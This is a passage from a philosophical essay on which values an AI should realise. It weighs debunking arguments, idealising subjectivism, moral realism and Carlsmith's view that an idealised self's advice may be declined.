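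How bad a result is depends largely on how wrong our values are. Dale and Saad contrast values that are roughly right, apart from some parochial categories, with values that are mistaken in ways of immense moral importance. If ours are roughly right, a result within the human range should be tolerable. If they are badly wrong, an AI acting on them would probably cause a moral catastrophe, though Dale and Saad say it would not obviously be worse than the ones we cause by acting on those values ourselves. That is doubtful, since a very powerful AI could act on our mistakes across many galaxies.

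The most ambitious debunking argument concludes that all our values are deeply mistaken and that we can't repair them, because any method of repair we chose would rest on the same values. A realist who accepted this would have no idea whether the merger was good or bad. Dale and Saad say such sweeping arguments are arguably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. They call debunking arguments in general extremely controversial, and claim only that they should affect how confident we are in different moral views.

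A subjectivist might hope to escape these debunking arguments. Nobody tries to debunk etiquette, because people's attitudes determine its rules, and a different history would have produced different manners rather than mistaken ones. The philosopher Sharon Street recommends a similar view of morality for this reason. Dale and Saad reply with the example of a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If this person would give up the belief after learning all the facts, including how it evolved, then on a subjectivist theory the belief is already false. People might likewise stop valuing their separateness once they understood how they came to value it. Learning about evolution would then help move an idealised humanity's values outside the human range, and a subjectivist would have to regard this as progress.

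### Judging by what people value now

Someone who judges by present values can condemn the merger because it leaves no friends, children or music, even if she finds no mistake in the reasoning that led to it. She counts any large departure from what people now care about as a loss, whether people reached it through hypnosis or wisdom. As with the Americans of 1800, this could lead her to condemn real improvements.

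Someone who judges the result by people's present values could reply that people want to learn as well as to have friends and music, and that most admit they may be wrong about something, so some changes of mind are gains by their own standards. This is a sensible amendment, but it moves her closer to idealising subjectivism. She adopts that view completely if she accepts every change that people would reach by what they now consider good reflection. To keep her position distinct, she has to hold on to some present values that no amount of reflection could overrule, and she needs a way to choose them.

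### Advice that one may decline

Carlsmith was once inclined towards idealising subjectivism and now favours a looser view. He imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines. It says that this is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that he can't understand its appeal in his present state. He could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the galaxy-sized Carlsmith says that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

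A strict subjectivist would have to ask whether this being came from the right procedure and, if so, obey it. Carlsmith thinks this makes people too passive about their own values. The problem is easiest to see in the simple theory that you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. Under this theory, a woman who already has full information should do whatever she would do. But she would do whatever she should, so the reasoning is circular. She could end the circle by simply choosing, and her choice would be correct by definition, but the theory gives her nothing to base it on.

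Theories that appeal to desires can avoid this circle, because a person can want something without having decided to want it. But Carlsmith also has a wider complaint that people who hold such theories tend to look for their values in another version of themselves, as a realist looks for them in the world, when some of the choices may be theirs to make. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend didn't have to accept that self's authority. What you would want under certain conditions is a fact about you, and you still have to decide how to respond to it.

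Idealised selves can still give useful advice. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can go anywhere, has unlimited patience, and sees other people's lives as vividly as his own. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He becomes less sure as he imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its mind and founding a civilisation whose concerns he can't understand. In the merger case, this suggests taking the idealised people's wish seriously as advice, especially if they can explain it, while remaining free to reject it.

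The case for following such advice seems strongest for people who are most unsure what they value. One argument for always following it is that if all good ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion, a person who rejects it loses something important, and if they lead to different conclusions, none is better than another, so she loses nothing by following one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay answered, rightly it seems, that this holds only for people without firm convictions, because someone who already cares deeply about something can lose it by deferring to a procedure whose result is largely arbitrary.

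Carlsmith calls the choices he has in mind infallible in a sense, because they don't try to match any standard. Another commenter thought this was the wrong word for something that can't be correct or incorrect, since nobody calls their taste in food infallible. Whichever word we use, suppose Amos hears an idealised, abolitionist version of himself and declines the advice. On Carlsmith's view, we can oppose him and point out any false beliefs behind his decision, but if he understands everything and still refuses, we can't say he has got his own values wrong.

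### What each judge can say

"Most possible results are bad" could be a claim about all the values any mind might have, or only about the values people could reach by reflecting well.

| Standard | Are most possible values bad? | Could most results of good human reflection be bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Idealising subjectivism | Yes, by the standard of what the judge's idealised self would want | Other people's could be bad for the judge, but her own can't be |
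| Moral realism | Yes, if few sets of values fit the moral truth | Yes, if reflection doesn't lead people towards the truth |
| Present values | Yes | Yes, if reflection usually takes people far from what they care about now |
| Carlsmith's view | Yes, by the values the judge decides to stand by | Yes, but rejecting them doesn't show that anyone reflected badly |

An idealising subjectivist therefore can't accept the whole arbitrariness claim about her own idealisation. If correct reflection could lead her almost anywhere, then almost anything could turn out to be good for her, and she can't consistently add that most of those outcomes would be bad. She can still say that most of the procedures a designer might run are faulty, and that their results would be bad by the standard of the correct one. This requires a single correct procedure with a reasonably definite result, because if several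 equally good idealised selves disagree, they may also disagree about which results are bad.

The realist can accept the whole claim, but she needs some access to the moral truth to support it. If she argues that evolution has left human reflection unreliable, she weakens her own judgement that the results are bad, because she reached that judgement by human reflection.

For someone who judges by present values, the claim is consistent and needs no theory of moral truth. The rest of the claim is a prediction about how far reflection takes people from the things they care about now. An idealising subjectivist could accept the whole prediction, including the merger, and still think an AI should help people merge.
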